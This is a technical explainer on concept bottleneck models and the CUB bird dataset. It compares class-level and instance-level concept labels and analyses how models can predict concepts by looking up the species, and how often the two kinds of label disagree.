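# Class-level and instance-level concept labels, and how purely neural networks learn the labelled concepts

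## Concept bottleneck models, the CUB bird dataset and two ways to label an image

A concept label records whether a named attribute, or concept, such as "black wing" or "yellow crown", applies to an image. Some image classifiers learn from these labels to predict an image's concepts first, and then predict its class, such as a bird species, from the concepts. The labels in a dataset can be instance-level or class-level. Someone assigns an instance-level label by looking at a single image and noting what it shows. A class-level label applies to a whole class, so every image in the class gets the same value.

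A photograph's class-level and instance-level labels for the same attribute can differ. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph of a bird in which the colour of the legs is not visible. The instance-level labels omit leg colour because the annotator could not see it. The class-level labels still include a leg colour because annotators recorded that colour in most photographs of the species.

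The class-level label may be correct for the species, but it is wrong for a photograph in which the legs are hidden. A model that learns from it has to output a leg colour for a picture that shows none, so it can only infer the colour from something else in the picture. Experiments are needed to tell whether such a model still uses the legs when they are visible, and most of the research on the two kinds of label addresses this question in some way.

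### How a concept bottleneck model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave this family of classifiers its current name and form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers had used the idea to recognise faces and animals around 2009, but largely dropped it when ordinary neural networks, trained to predict the answer directly from pixels, became more accurate.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of two functions. The first, $g$, maps an image $x$ to $k$ numbers, one for each concept, and the second, $f$, maps those numbers to a class. The prediction is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, so $f$ has access to the image only through the $k$ numbers, which form the bottleneck. To build a CBM, Koh and colleagues only need to resize one layer of an existing network to $k$ neurons and add a training penalty that pulls each neuron's output towards the label of its concept. Each of these neurons is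 a concept unit, and its output is a concept score. In their bird model, $k$ is 112, and $f$ is a single linear layer that turns the 112 scores into a prediction over 200 species.

Concept bottleneck models are attractive because a person can read the concept scores and change them. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray can overwrite that score and let $f$ compute the diagnosis again. This is called intervention, and it only makes sense if the "bone spur" score actually represents bone spurs.

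Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two functions:

- Independent training fits $f$ and $g$ separately. $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from images, and $f$ learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. Only at test time does $f$ receive the output of $g$, errors included.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, in the same way, and then fits $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces. $f$ can therefore adapt to the mistakes $g$ tends to make.
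- Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}$, where $L_Y$ is the error on the class, $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ a weight that the researcher sets. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier with no interest in concepts; as $\lambda$ grows without limit it approaches the sequential scheme.

What a concept unit learns depends on the training signal that $g$ receives. Under independent and sequential training, $g$ is trained on concept labels only. Under joint training, the class error also flows back into $g$ and can shift a concept score towards whatever helps to separate the classes. Joint training therefore gives $g$ a second source of class information, in addition to any in the concept labels.

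Concept scores can be soft or hard. A soft score is either a probability between 0 and 1 or a logit, the real number that the logistic function converts into a probability. A hard score is 0 or 1. Suppose the "black wing" unit outputs a logit of 2 for one photograph and 0.5 for another, corresponding to probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.62. Both round to a hard score of 1, so $f$ receives the same value for both photographs. Soft scores preserve the difference, and $f$ can use it whether or not it has anything to do with wings. Koh and colleagues feed $f$ the logits in their sequential and joint bird models, while the independent scheme trains $f$ on the binary labels.

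Two measures summarise how well a CBM performs. Task accuracy is the share of images for which $f(g(x))$ gives the right class. Concept accuracy is the share of concept labels that $g(x)$ gets right, averaged over the concepts. On the bird images Koh and colleagues report the following errors, which are one minus the accuracy:

| Model | Task error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 3.4% |
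| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

An ordinary network has no concept units, so for the last row they trained linear classifiers to predict each concept from the network's internal activations.

Koh and colleagues take a concept error near 3% to suggest that the predicted concepts line up with the true ones. They add in a footnote that a model relying on a spurious correlation can also score well if the images used for checking are skewed in the same way as the training images. The bird labels here are class-level, so the 3% measures how often the predictions disagree with what the species usually looks like, and nobody compared those predictions with what each photograph shows. Most concepts are also absent from most birds, so a model that output "absent" every time would already have a fairly high concept accuracy. Koh and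 colleagues counter this in training by giving more weight to the rarer positive labels.

The concept embedding model (CEM) is a later variant. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) describes it as representing each concept by a high-dimensional vector while still predicting the concept's value as an intermediate step. The class predictor uses these vectors, which give it more information when the list of concepts leaves out features that matter for the class.

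### The CUB dataset

Nearly all the evidence on class-level labels comes from one collection of bird photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues describe how they built it in a July 2011 technical report, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They searched Flickr for photographs of 200 species, then had several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, check each photograph so that they could remove bad ones. That left 11,788 images, about 60 for most species.

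CUB's creators chose birds because all birds have the same basic parts, so one vocabulary can describe very different species. Classifying birds is also hard. Even expert birdwatchers can barely tell some sparrow species apart, photographs of a single species vary a lot with lighting and pose, and branches often hide part of the bird.

The vocabulary comes from an online tool for identifying birds. It has 28 groups of attributes, such as belly colour, bill shape and wing pattern. Each group offers several options (belly colour has 15), which makes 312 binary attributes. Most describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular body part. For each image, one crowd worker answered the attribute questions and rated their certainty as "not visible", "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". According to Collins and colleagues, the worker gave one rating for each whole group. A worker unsure whether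 a belly was red or reddish-brown could mark the belly colour as a guess, but could not record that those were the two colours they were considering.

CUB also has keypoints, which give the pixel positions of 15 body parts and whether each part is visible. Wah and colleagues asked five workers per image to mark these positions and took the median, whereas each attribute label, such as beak colour, came from one worker. The keypoints make it possible to check whether a trained model's "wing" score depends on the region of the image that contains the wing, and few other datasets with attribute labels allow that.

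According to the dataset's official Caltech page, CUB's test images may overlap with ImageNet, a much larger image collection on which researchers commonly pretrain their networks. This matters for the accuracy figures above because Koh and colleagues start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Their ordinary network and their CBMs share that starting point, so any overlap matters more for absolute species accuracy than for the comparison between the ordinary network and the CBMs.

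### From 312 instance-level labels to 112 class-level ones

CUB was published with instance-level labels. Koh and colleagues produced the class-level labels that most CBM research uses in a processing step they describe in an appendix.

They begin with majority voting within each species. Write $a_{ij} = 1$ if the worker who annotated image $i$ marked attribute $j$ as present, and 0 otherwise. For a species $s$ with $n_s$ images, the class-level label is

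$$c_{sj} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i \in s} a_{ij} > \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Every image of the species then receives $c_{sj}$ in place of its own $a_{ij}$. In their example, if more than 50% of crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having black wings. If a species has 60 photographs and workers marked "black wing" in 35 of them, the other 25 become positive as well. If they marked it in only 28, those 28 become negative.

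Next they keep only the attributes present in at least 10 species after the vote, which leaves 112 of the 312. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub* lists them. All 28 groups still have at least one attribute, but many are much smaller. Of the 15 wing colours, only brown, grey, yellow, black, white and buff remain, so "red wing", a popular example in papers on CBMs, is gone. Black is the only eye colour left out of 14, and notched is the only tail shape left out of six.

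The outcome is a dataset in which 11,788 images share at most 200 different lists of concept labels, one per species.

Koh and colleagues say they did this because the annotations are noisy. Each came from a single crowd worker who was not a bird expert, and some of the options are hard to tell apart, so for the same species some workers might mark a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one. Voting is a sensible way to correct such errors if the attribute is constant within the species. If each of 60 workers were right 70% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Voting would not average out a systematic confusion, such as red with rufous, but it would still give every image of the species the same labels.

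Koh and colleagues acknowledge that treating all birds of a species alike is an approximation. They consider it mostly true for CUB, except when a part is hidden from view or when birds of the same species differ by sex or age. For example, one of the 200 species is the Red-winged Blackbird, whose males are black with a red shoulder patch and whose females are streaky brown. If most of the photographs show males, the majority vote gives the females black wings too, even if no annotator made a mistake. Saralajew and colleagues find that class-level and instance-level labels disagree on nearly one in five image-concept pairs. These disagreements include both exceptions of this kind and annotation errors.

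CUB records whether each concept is visible in each image, so the information needed to handle hidden parts was available. Koh and colleagues use this record when they simulate a person correcting concepts at test time, so that hidden parts are not corrected, but they do not use it in training. A photograph without visible legs therefore still trains the leg-colour unit towards the species' leg colour.

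The vote also discards the size of the majority. CUB came from the start with a file that gives, for each of the 200 species and 312 attributes, the percentage of the time that a human considered the attribute present, according to the dataset's README (a copy is in GitHub's *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). After the vote, an attribute at 51% and one at 99% are both recorded as 1.

Later work mostly uses the processed labels. PyTorch Concepts, a software library for building models of this type, downloads the files that Koh and colleagues prepared and loads CUB with the majority-voted labels by default. The original annotations are still available, so researchers using CUB can choose between class-level and instance-level labels.

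### Other datasets with concept labels

Other datasets are designed with only one of the two kinds of label. Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of mammal photographs, is class-level. It has one list of attributes for each animal class, as its predecessor did, and no attribute labels for individual images. The CUB README cites that predecessor as the model for its per-species file.

Several other common datasets have instance-level labels. CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, labels each X-ray for 14 concepts and marks some labels as uncertain. Collins and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from this mark whether a person was unsure or the uncertainty arose when the annotations were extracted. For SkinCon, dermatologists marked clinical signs in each photograph of skin disease. In CelebA, each celebrity portrait has its own set of facial attribute labels.

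Besides CUB, Koh and colleagues used a dataset with instance-level labels. It comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it, and the task is to grade the severity of the disease from an X-ray. Radiologists assessed concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space on each knee, so two knees of the same grade can have different labels. But not every label is instance-level. For patients who never reached a certain grade in either knee, the radiologists assessed only the narrowing of the joint space. Following earlier work, Koh and colleagues set the remaining concepts to zero for these patients. Like majority-voted labels, these zeros rest on an assumption about a group, in this case that patients without diagnosed arthritis show no signs of it.

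### Purity and grounding

One can ask what information a trained concept unit's output carries and which part of the image that output depends on. These two questions are easy to confuse.

A unit is pure to the degree that its score carries the information its concept label carries and no more. The label may itself be informative about other things. In a dataset where most black-winged birds also have black tails, the "black wing" label helps predict whether the tail is black, and so does a pure unit's score. A unit is impure if its score predicts the tail, or the species, better than the label does. Researchers have turned this idea into formal measures of purity.

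A unit is grounded if its score depends on the visible evidence for its concept. For example, a grounded "black wing" score responds to changes in the wing. Saralajew and colleagues use the word this way when they describe a score that predicts its label well but relies on image features a person would not accept as evidence for the concept.

A unit can be pure without being grounded. For example, a "black wing" unit trained on class-level labels might output 1 for every image of a species whose label is 1, and 0 for every other image, but compute this from the shape and markings of the head, which are often enough to identify a species. Its output matches the label exactly, so it carries only the label's information and would be pure by any measure. Yet blurring the head could change the output, while blurring the wing would not.

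The head is a realistic choice for this example. Saralajew and colleagues trained a model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image, so they could trace the evidence for each score. With class-level labels, the patch used for a body, wing or tail concept was often on the head. This is evidence about the units' grounding, but their purity has to be measured separately.

Conversely, a unit can be well grounded but impure. It might respond only to the wing, but give a slightly higher soft score to glossy black than to dull black. If glossiness differs between species, the score then contains information about the species that the label "black wing" does not. Blurring parts of the image would show that the unit is well grounded, but would not reveal the impurity. Detecting it would require training a classifier on the unit's scores and finding that they provide more information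 about the species than the labels do.

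## Why identical labels within a class let a model answer from the class

Class-level labels by themselves, whatever the network, make it possible for a "black wing" unit to score perfectly without looking at the wing.

Let $Y$ be the species in an image and $C_j$ the class-level label for concept $j$. All images of a species share the label, so $C_j = t_j(Y)$, where $t_j$ is a table with one entry per species. Once the species is known, no uncertainty about the label remains. In the notation of information theory, the conditional entropy of the label given the species is zero:

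$$H(C_j \mid Y) = 0$$

A model can predict the label in two ways. An attribute detector finds the wing and outputs 1 if it is black. Class lookup first recognises the species, $\hat{y}(x)$, and then outputs the stored value $t_j(\hat{y}(x))$. If class lookup always gets the species right, its output equals the label on every image and its concept loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Saralajew and colleagues argue that on CUB, a model that identifies the species can reach 100% concept accuracy from a per-class table, without inspecting any attribute. If a network's internal features distinguish the species, the weights from those features to the concept units can store the same information instead of a literal table.

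An attribute detector can match the accuracy of class lookup only if every photograph shows the attributes in its label. When the wing is hidden, the detector has no visual evidence to use, while class lookup still returns the right label. Saralajew and colleagues report about 82% agreement between class-level and instance-level labels, and treat this as the highest concept accuracy that a model relying on visible evidence could reach on class-level labels. That limit is probably too low, because some disagreements are annotators' mistakes, which a good detector would not repeat. But hidden parts and atypical birds do put a detector at a disadvantage.

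Class lookup can give low concept error even when the model misidentifies some species, because mistaking one species for another produces errors only on the concepts where the two differ. Koh and colleagues report that about one label in ten is positive for the average concept. At that rate, two species picked at random would differ on roughly 18% of concepts ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$). Their ordinary network misidentifies 17.5% of the birds, so looking up the labels of its predicted species would give a concept error of about $0.175 \times 0.18$, or 3.2%. This rough estimate is close to the 3.1% to 3.4% they measured for their CBMs. We would therefore expect such low concept errors from either attribute detectors or class lookup.

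### An example with four species

Suppose a dataset has four species and three concepts, and black wings always go with black tails:

| Species | Black wing | Black tail | Yellow crown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that every photograph shows the whole bird and that no label is wrong. The "black wing" unit could learn any of several rules:

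| Rule | A | B | C | D | Fits the "black wing" labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wing is black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The tail is black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The species is A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The crown is yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No, wrong on B and C |

The labels rule out the crown, but the other three rules fit them equally well, and more photographs of the same four species would not change that. Adding a fifth species with black wings and a white tail would eliminate the tail rule but not class lookup, which would only need to become "A, B or the fifth species". The "yellow crown" unit has a similar problem, because no other attribute in the table matches its labels but "the species is A or C" does.

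Adding species can therefore separate one attribute from another, but it cannot separate an attribute from the list of species that have it. That requires labels that vary within a species, or a test on species absent from training, whose attributes the model cannot look up by class. The usual CUB test images show the same 200 species as the training images, so high concept accuracy on them does not show whether a model recognises the attributes or infers them from the species.

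Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, built a dataset with the same ambiguity. Each image shows three playing cards, the concepts are the individual cards, and the class is the poker hand. In the class-level version, each of six hands always consists of the same three cards. The Two and the Four of Hearts occur only in the straight flush, so an image contains both or neither, and a model cannot learn from the labels which pixels belong to which card. The paper also lists the Three of Hearts as inseparable from these two, but its table shows that card in the straight as well. The Four of Clubs appears in two hands, with different other cards in each, and its unit responded mainly to the right card. But "three of a kind or a straight" would fit the labels for the Four of Clubs equally well.

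In CUB, every concept applies to at least 10 species, so none is simply another name for one species. Attributes can still be predictable from one another without coinciding exactly. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give the example of a fruit dataset with cherries but no strawberries, in which "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always go together. They also state a theorem for imperfect correlations. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values serve as clues to another concept. Each clue occurs in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images, and when it occurs it points to the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

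$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The first term covers misleading clues, and the second covers images with no clues. With ten clues that each occur in 30% of images and are right 95% of the time, the bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10}$, or about 8%. The second term assumes the clues occur independently, which bird attributes do not, so the number is only illustrative. But the example shows how a unit could predict tail colour fairly well from the wing, breast and crown, without looking at the tail or identifying the species.

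Correlation of this kind can even raise concept accuracy. In an experiment with images of digits in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), the concept accuracy of CEMs rose as the share of images with matching colour and number increased from 0% to 100%, because a model can predict the number from the colour. But Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) found in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* that high correlation makes a model less likely to be able to distinguish the concepts. Changing the weights in the loss helped somewhat in their first tests.

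A similar ambiguity arises in models that learn concepts from class labels alone. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. A model can recognise the two digits and add them, or it can record only whether each digit is odd. Both methods give the right answer for every pair, so both can reach the same training loss. The parallel with CUB is loose because CUB's concepts are labelled, but there too a model can reach the lowest possible loss with concepts that nobody intended.

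### Why hard scores do not prevent class lookup

Rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 removes the class information in small differences between soft scores, but class lookup does not depend on those differences, because the values in its table are already 0 or 1. In the example above, a model that recognises species B outputs (1, 1, 0), and no other species has that combination. Eight binary concepts are enough in principle to give 200 species different combinations, since $2^8 = 256$, and CUB has 112 concepts. Saralajew and colleagues describe the class-level vector of each CUB species as unique, so hard scores that match it identify the species.

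Perfect attribute detectors would also output (1, 1, 0) for a clearly visible bird of species B, so it is not a fault in itself that a hard vector identifies the species. But the vector does not show whether the model inferred the species from the attributes or the attributes from the species.

### Why a model may learn the attribute anyway

Several rules can reach the lowest loss, and which one a network learns depends on how easily training finds it. This is a reason to expect some units to become attribute detectors even with class-level labels. Suppose 70 unrelated species, including blackbirds, woodpeckers and seabirds, have black wings. A unit that used class lookup would have to respond to 70 differently shaped birds and to none of the other 130 species, whereas an attribute detector could use one visual feature for all 70. The more varied the species that share an attribute, the more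 likely it is that the attribute is the simplest feature they have in common.

Koh and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain an experiment with backgrounds. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and gave each species its own type of background, so that all robins might appear against the sky. For testing, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species. The ordinary network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the three kinds of CBM. They attribute the difference to the fact that species that share a concept appear against different backgrounds, which makes the background a poor guide to the concept.

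The experiment supports the idea that sharing concepts across species discourages some shortcuts. It provides less evidence about whether a model recognises the species from the bird itself and infers the concepts from the species. Pasting a bird onto a new background keeps its head in the image, so a unit that infers wing colour from the head would pass this test.

Raman and colleagues offer further evidence that variety matters. They trained models on between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in a dataset and measured how far a concept's score could differ between two images with the same label for that concept. On CUB and two other datasets, the differences shrank when the training data contained more combinations. However, a model that identified the class perfectly and looked up its labels would also give the same score to every image with the same class-level label, so this measure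 cannot distinguish such a model from one that detects the concept in the image.

Class lookup should also be easy. All 112 units in a standard CBM draw on the same internal features, so once the network has features that distinguish the species, every unit can use them. Joint training also favours such features directly, because they reduce the class error. An attribute shared only by close relatives, such as a bill shape found mainly in gulls, may be no easier to detect than the general look of a gull. Even a unit that starts out as a good detector will keep making errors on photographs in which the relevant body part is hidden, and it can reduce those errors by using the species. A unit may well end up combining detection with class lookup. The theory does not determine the proportion, so one has to test the trained model.

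### What changes with instance-level labels

With instance-level labels, two photographs of the same species can have different labels, and no table of species can match both. To see how much this costs class lookup, let $p$ be the share of a species' images that are labelled as having the concept. A predictor that knows only the species must give the same answer for all of them. If it answers 1, it is wrong on a share $1-p$ of the images, and if it answers 0, it is wrong on a share $p$. The better choice is the majority value, with an error of

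$$\min(p,\, 1-p)$$

The class-only baseline is the average of this quantity over all species and concepts, with each species weighted by its number of images. Suppose the four species above have equally many images and the following instance-level labels for "black wing":

| Species | Share labelled "black wing" ($p$) | Best class-only answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 5% |
| B | 60% | 1 | 40% |
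| C | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| D | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The baseline error is 13.75%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from species B. Class lookup still makes no errors on species D. With instance-level labels, class lookup therefore makes errors only to the extent that the labels vary within a class.

For soft scores, the best class-only answer is $p$, which leaves an average cross-entropy loss of $H(C_j \mid Y)$, the conditional entropy from the start of this section. This loss is zero for class-level labels and positive if the labels within any species differ.

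If a model predicts concepts from the species alone, its best hard prediction for each concept is the majority value within that species, which is also the class-level label that majority voting produces. Its error rate on instance-level labels is therefore the rate at which the class-level and instance-level labels disagree, apart from small differences due to processing. The two kinds of label agree about 82% of the time on CUB, so a model that recognised every species and ignored the attributes would have a concept accuracy of about 82% on instance-level labels.

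Variation in the labels does not always give a model a reason to look at the attribute. Suppose a species always has black wings, all of them visible, but annotators wrongly mark 20% of the photographs as "not black". Class lookup has an error of 20%, and so does a perfect wing detector, since nothing in the image predicts the annotators' slips. The detector only gains an advantage when labels vary together with something visible. If the image determines the species, the most that a model can gain over class lookup, measured in cross-entropy, is

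$$H(C_j \mid Y) - H(C_j \mid X)$$

where $X$ is the image. The second term is the part of the variation that no model could predict from the image.

Even this gain may not come from the right part of the bird. A unit could detect the streaked breast of a female Red-winged Blackbird and predict from it that her wings are not black. It would then be using a finer table, with separate entries for males and females. Heidemann and colleagues note that a binary concept label does not show where in the image the concept is, so it is unclear which features a model relies on. Instance-level labels make the species a less reliable shortcut, but a model can still use others.

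### When majority voting makes the labels better or worse

For an attribute that really is constant within a species, majority voting is very reliable. Suppose a species has 59 images, about the average in CUB, and each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong only if at least 30 of the 59 annotators make a mistake, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=30}^{59} \binom{59}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{59-k} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-7}$$

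CUB needs 22,400 votes, one for each combination of its 200 species and 112 concepts. If all of them were of this kind, the expected number of wrong votes would be 0.003. Without voting, about 264,000 of the 1.32 million instance-level labels would be wrong. Voting would still correct most errors if the annotators were worse, but at an error rate of 40%, about 6% of the votes would be wrong.

If only 60% of a species' photographs show an attribute, the vote comes out positive and the other 40% get a wrong label, even if the annotators never make a mistake. That is about 24 wrong labels for 59 photographs, or about 2,360 for 5,900. A larger vote makes it more certain that the majority is positive, but the photographs in the minority still get the wrong label.

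As long as the vote gives the label that is typical of the species, it removes the annotators' errors but mislabels the atypical photographs. Voting therefore improves the labels only if annotators err more often than photographs are atypical. With annotators who are wrong 20% of the time, voting helps if 5% of the photographs are atypical, and doubles the number of wrong labels if 40% are.

The two kinds of error also affect training differently. If annotators' mistakes are random, a model cannot predict them in new images, and they partly cancel out over many images. The errors that voting introduces follow the species exactly, so a model can learn to reproduce them, which raises its concept accuracy.

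CUB's instance-level labels alone don't show which kind of error would be more common for a given attribute. If 80% of a species' photographs are labelled "black wing", perhaps all the birds have black wings and annotators mislabelled a fifth of the photographs, or perhaps the labels are right and a fifth of the birds look different. Only one worker labelled each photograph, so both explanations would produce the same share.

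## How often class-level labels disagree with what annotators saw

Class lookup and attribute detection give different answers only on photographs that do not match their class-level labels. In an October 2026 preprint, Saralajew and colleagues, at NEC Labs Europe and the Politecnico di Torino, counted these mismatches. For each CUB photograph and each of the 112 concepts, they checked whether the annotator's label matched the class-level label for the species.

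The labels match on about 82% of pairs. Among the pairs that annotators rated "definitely", about 55% of the total, they match about 84% of the time. The other pairs must then match about 80% of the time, a difference of only about four points. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural and does not come from annotators' guesses. But the certainty ratings may be a poor guide to who is right, since an annotator who calls a brown wing buff may be sure of it.

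In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the annotator marked the concept as present but the class-level label is "absent". An average photograph has about 20 disagreements among the 112 concepts. In about 13 of them, the vote removed a concept that the annotator had marked, and in the other 7 it added a concept that the annotator had not marked.

### Where the disagreements come from

Saralajew and colleagues name three sources of disagreement, the first of which is parts that are not visible. Annotators often could not see wing and tail attributes, and agreement on these is lower than on overall colour or size. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used only photographs that clearly showed all the relevant body regions in its experiment with two sparrow species, because participants could not have checked the model's predictions about parts they couldn't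 see.

Hidden parts lower the overall agreement less than one might expect. Suppose a worker cannot see the wing and marks no wing colour, while the class-level label for black is "present". The 112 concepts include six wing colours, and the two kinds of label disagree on black but agree on the other five. This disagreement belongs to the smaller group, in which the vote added a concept. Hidden parts can contribute to the larger group only indirectly, by lowering an attribute's share of the votes below half.

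The second source is variation within a species, by sex, age or plumage. *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015) describes NABirds, a later bird dataset for which ornithologists split species into "visual categories" wherever such differences change a bird's appearance. They split two species of hawk into six categories, whereas CUB has one class per species.

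The third source is annotator error. In one of Saralajew and colleagues' examples, only the bird's head is visible, but the worker also labelled its body and tail. A worker who marks a brown wing as buff creates two disagreements, one in each direction, so such mistakes do not explain why nearly two thirds of the disagreements are in the same direction.

Split votes could explain the direction of the disagreements. If 40% of annotators mark a species' wings as brown, 35% as grey and 25% as buff, no colour passes half, so the class-level label is "absent" for all three and every annotator's answer conflicts with it. The birds may really differ, or they may all have the same greyish-brown wings and the annotators chose different names for the colour. The direction of the disagreements therefore does not show whether the birds or the annotators vary.

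### Why one study found 57.5% agreement

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *SUB*. On 17 attributes, 57.5% of the annotators' labels in CUB agreed with the class-level ones. They were comparing the quality of CUB's labels with that of the labels on synthetic bird images they had made for testing CBMs.

The 57.5% figure appears to cover only photographs whose class-level label is "present". Bader and colleagues write that they grouped the images by the presence of the attribute in the class-level labels, which is slightly ambiguous. But when they counted all photographs, agreement was 79.4% on the attributes used in their benchmark, which would be hard to reconcile with 57.5% unless the lower figure came from a subset of the photographs. The same count over all the CUB concepts gave 82.5%, nearly equal to Saralajew and colleagues' 82%.

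Under a strict majority vote, agreement on "present" labels cannot fall below 50%, so 57.5% is close to the minimum. Many of the votes on these attributes must have been narrow.

Both figures can hold because most class-level labels are "absent". Two of Bader and colleagues' results suggest that about 80% are. They tested a CBM that learns each concept separately, and it almost never reported an attribute in the synthetic images, whether or not the attribute was there. On CUB's own test images, its concept accuracy was 79.4%, roughly what a model would get by always answering "absent". They also calculated that random guessing among the options in each attribute group would match 74.6% of the class-level labels. Given the sizes of the groups, this implies that about 20% of the labels are "present".

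Always answering "absent" would therefore be right on about 80% of the class-level labels. Combined with Saralajew and colleagues' figures, this gives the following estimate for the 112 concepts in an average photograph:

| | Class-level "present" | Class-level "absent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked it | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Annotator did not mark it | 7 | 77 | 84 |
| Total | 22 | 90 | 112 |

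The class-level labels agree with the annotator on 92 of 112 concepts, or 82%, but 77 of those 92 are concepts that neither marks as present. The annotator agrees with 15 of the 22 concepts that the class-level labels mark as present, or 68%. The 17 attributes in Bader and colleagues' comparison are below that average, at 57.5%. The class-level labels also leave out 13 of the 28 concepts that the annotator marked, nearly half.

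The 20% share of "present" labels is higher than the ratio of about 1:9 present to absent labels in Koh and colleagues' paper would suggest. Their ratio is an average over concepts, and rare concepts affect it most. For example, a concept found in half of all species has a ratio of 1:1 and one found in 5% has a ratio of 1:19. These average 1:10, although 27.5% of the labels are "present". With the higher share, two species picked at random could differ on up to 32% of concepts rather than 18%, so the earlier estimate of 3.2% for the concept error from class lookup rises to as much as 5.6%. The true value is probably lower, since networks mostly confuse species that look alike.

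Always answering "absent" would be right about 75% of the time (84 of 112) on instance-level labels. This is lower than on class-level labels because annotators marked more concepts than the vote kept. A model that scores below this kind of baseline can still be useful. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), a model for detecting signs of pain in sheep's faces had 80.1% concept accuracy, below the 86.9% for a constant answer, but it was better at finding the rarer signs that indicate pain.

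### How well the annotators' labels identify the species

Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the instance-level labels predict the species. They trained classifiers to identify which of the 200 species a photograph showed, using only the annotator's 112 labels for that photograph and not the image itself. The best classifier, a small neural network with two hidden layers, was right on 37.5% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. A linear classifier and boosted decision trees did somewhat worse than the network.

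With class-level labels for the same 112 concepts, a classifier could reach 100%, because each species has its own list of values.

In the same preprint, a CBM and a CEM trained on class-level labels identify 73% and 77% of the test birds. Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band" rather than a ceiling, so they do not attribute everything above it to leakage or class lookup. They give two reasons for this.

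The classifiers used one non-expert's noisy answers, and more accurate answers about the same attributes would probably identify more species. An image model's soft scores can also carry visual detail that a binary label leaves out, such as how bright a yellow breast is. The amount of training data may matter too. The training split has 4,796 photographs, about 24 per species, which is not many for learning to identify 200 species from 112 noisy labels.

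When Saralajew and colleagues hid every label rated below "definitely", accuracy fell well below 37.5%, because this removed more information than noise. The binary annotations therefore cannot account for accuracies above 70%, but the test does not establish how much of the gap comes from finer visual detail and how much from recognising the species.

### Does a concept accuracy above 82% require species cues?

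Saralajew and colleagues treat 82% as the limit for a model that relies on visible evidence, so they conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by using cues to the species. But this limit is too low if annotators make mistakes that a good detector would not repeat.

How far this can raise a detector's score depends on how often annotators err. Let $e$ be the share of pairs on which the annotator's label is wrong about the photograph, and $d$ the share on which the class-level label is wrong about it. Because labels are binary, the two disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If the errors are independent,

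$$0.18 = e(1-d) + d(1-e), \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{0.18 - e}{1 - 2e}$$

A perfect detector would match the class-level labels on a share $1-d$ of pairs:

| Annotator error $e$ | Class-level error $d$ | Perfect detector's score on class-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 82% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 95.7% |

The CBM and CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels have concept accuracies of about 95%. A perfect detector would reach this only if annotators were wrong on about 14% of photograph-concept pairs, or 16 of the 112 concepts in each photograph. Choosing the wrong colour produces two wrong labels, so those 16 errors could come from eight wrong answers to the 28 attribute questions. The annotators' error rate would have to be even higher for a real detector, which makes its own mistakes. It would also have to be higher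 if annotators often made the same error and outvoted the correct answer, because the class-level label would then be wrong too.

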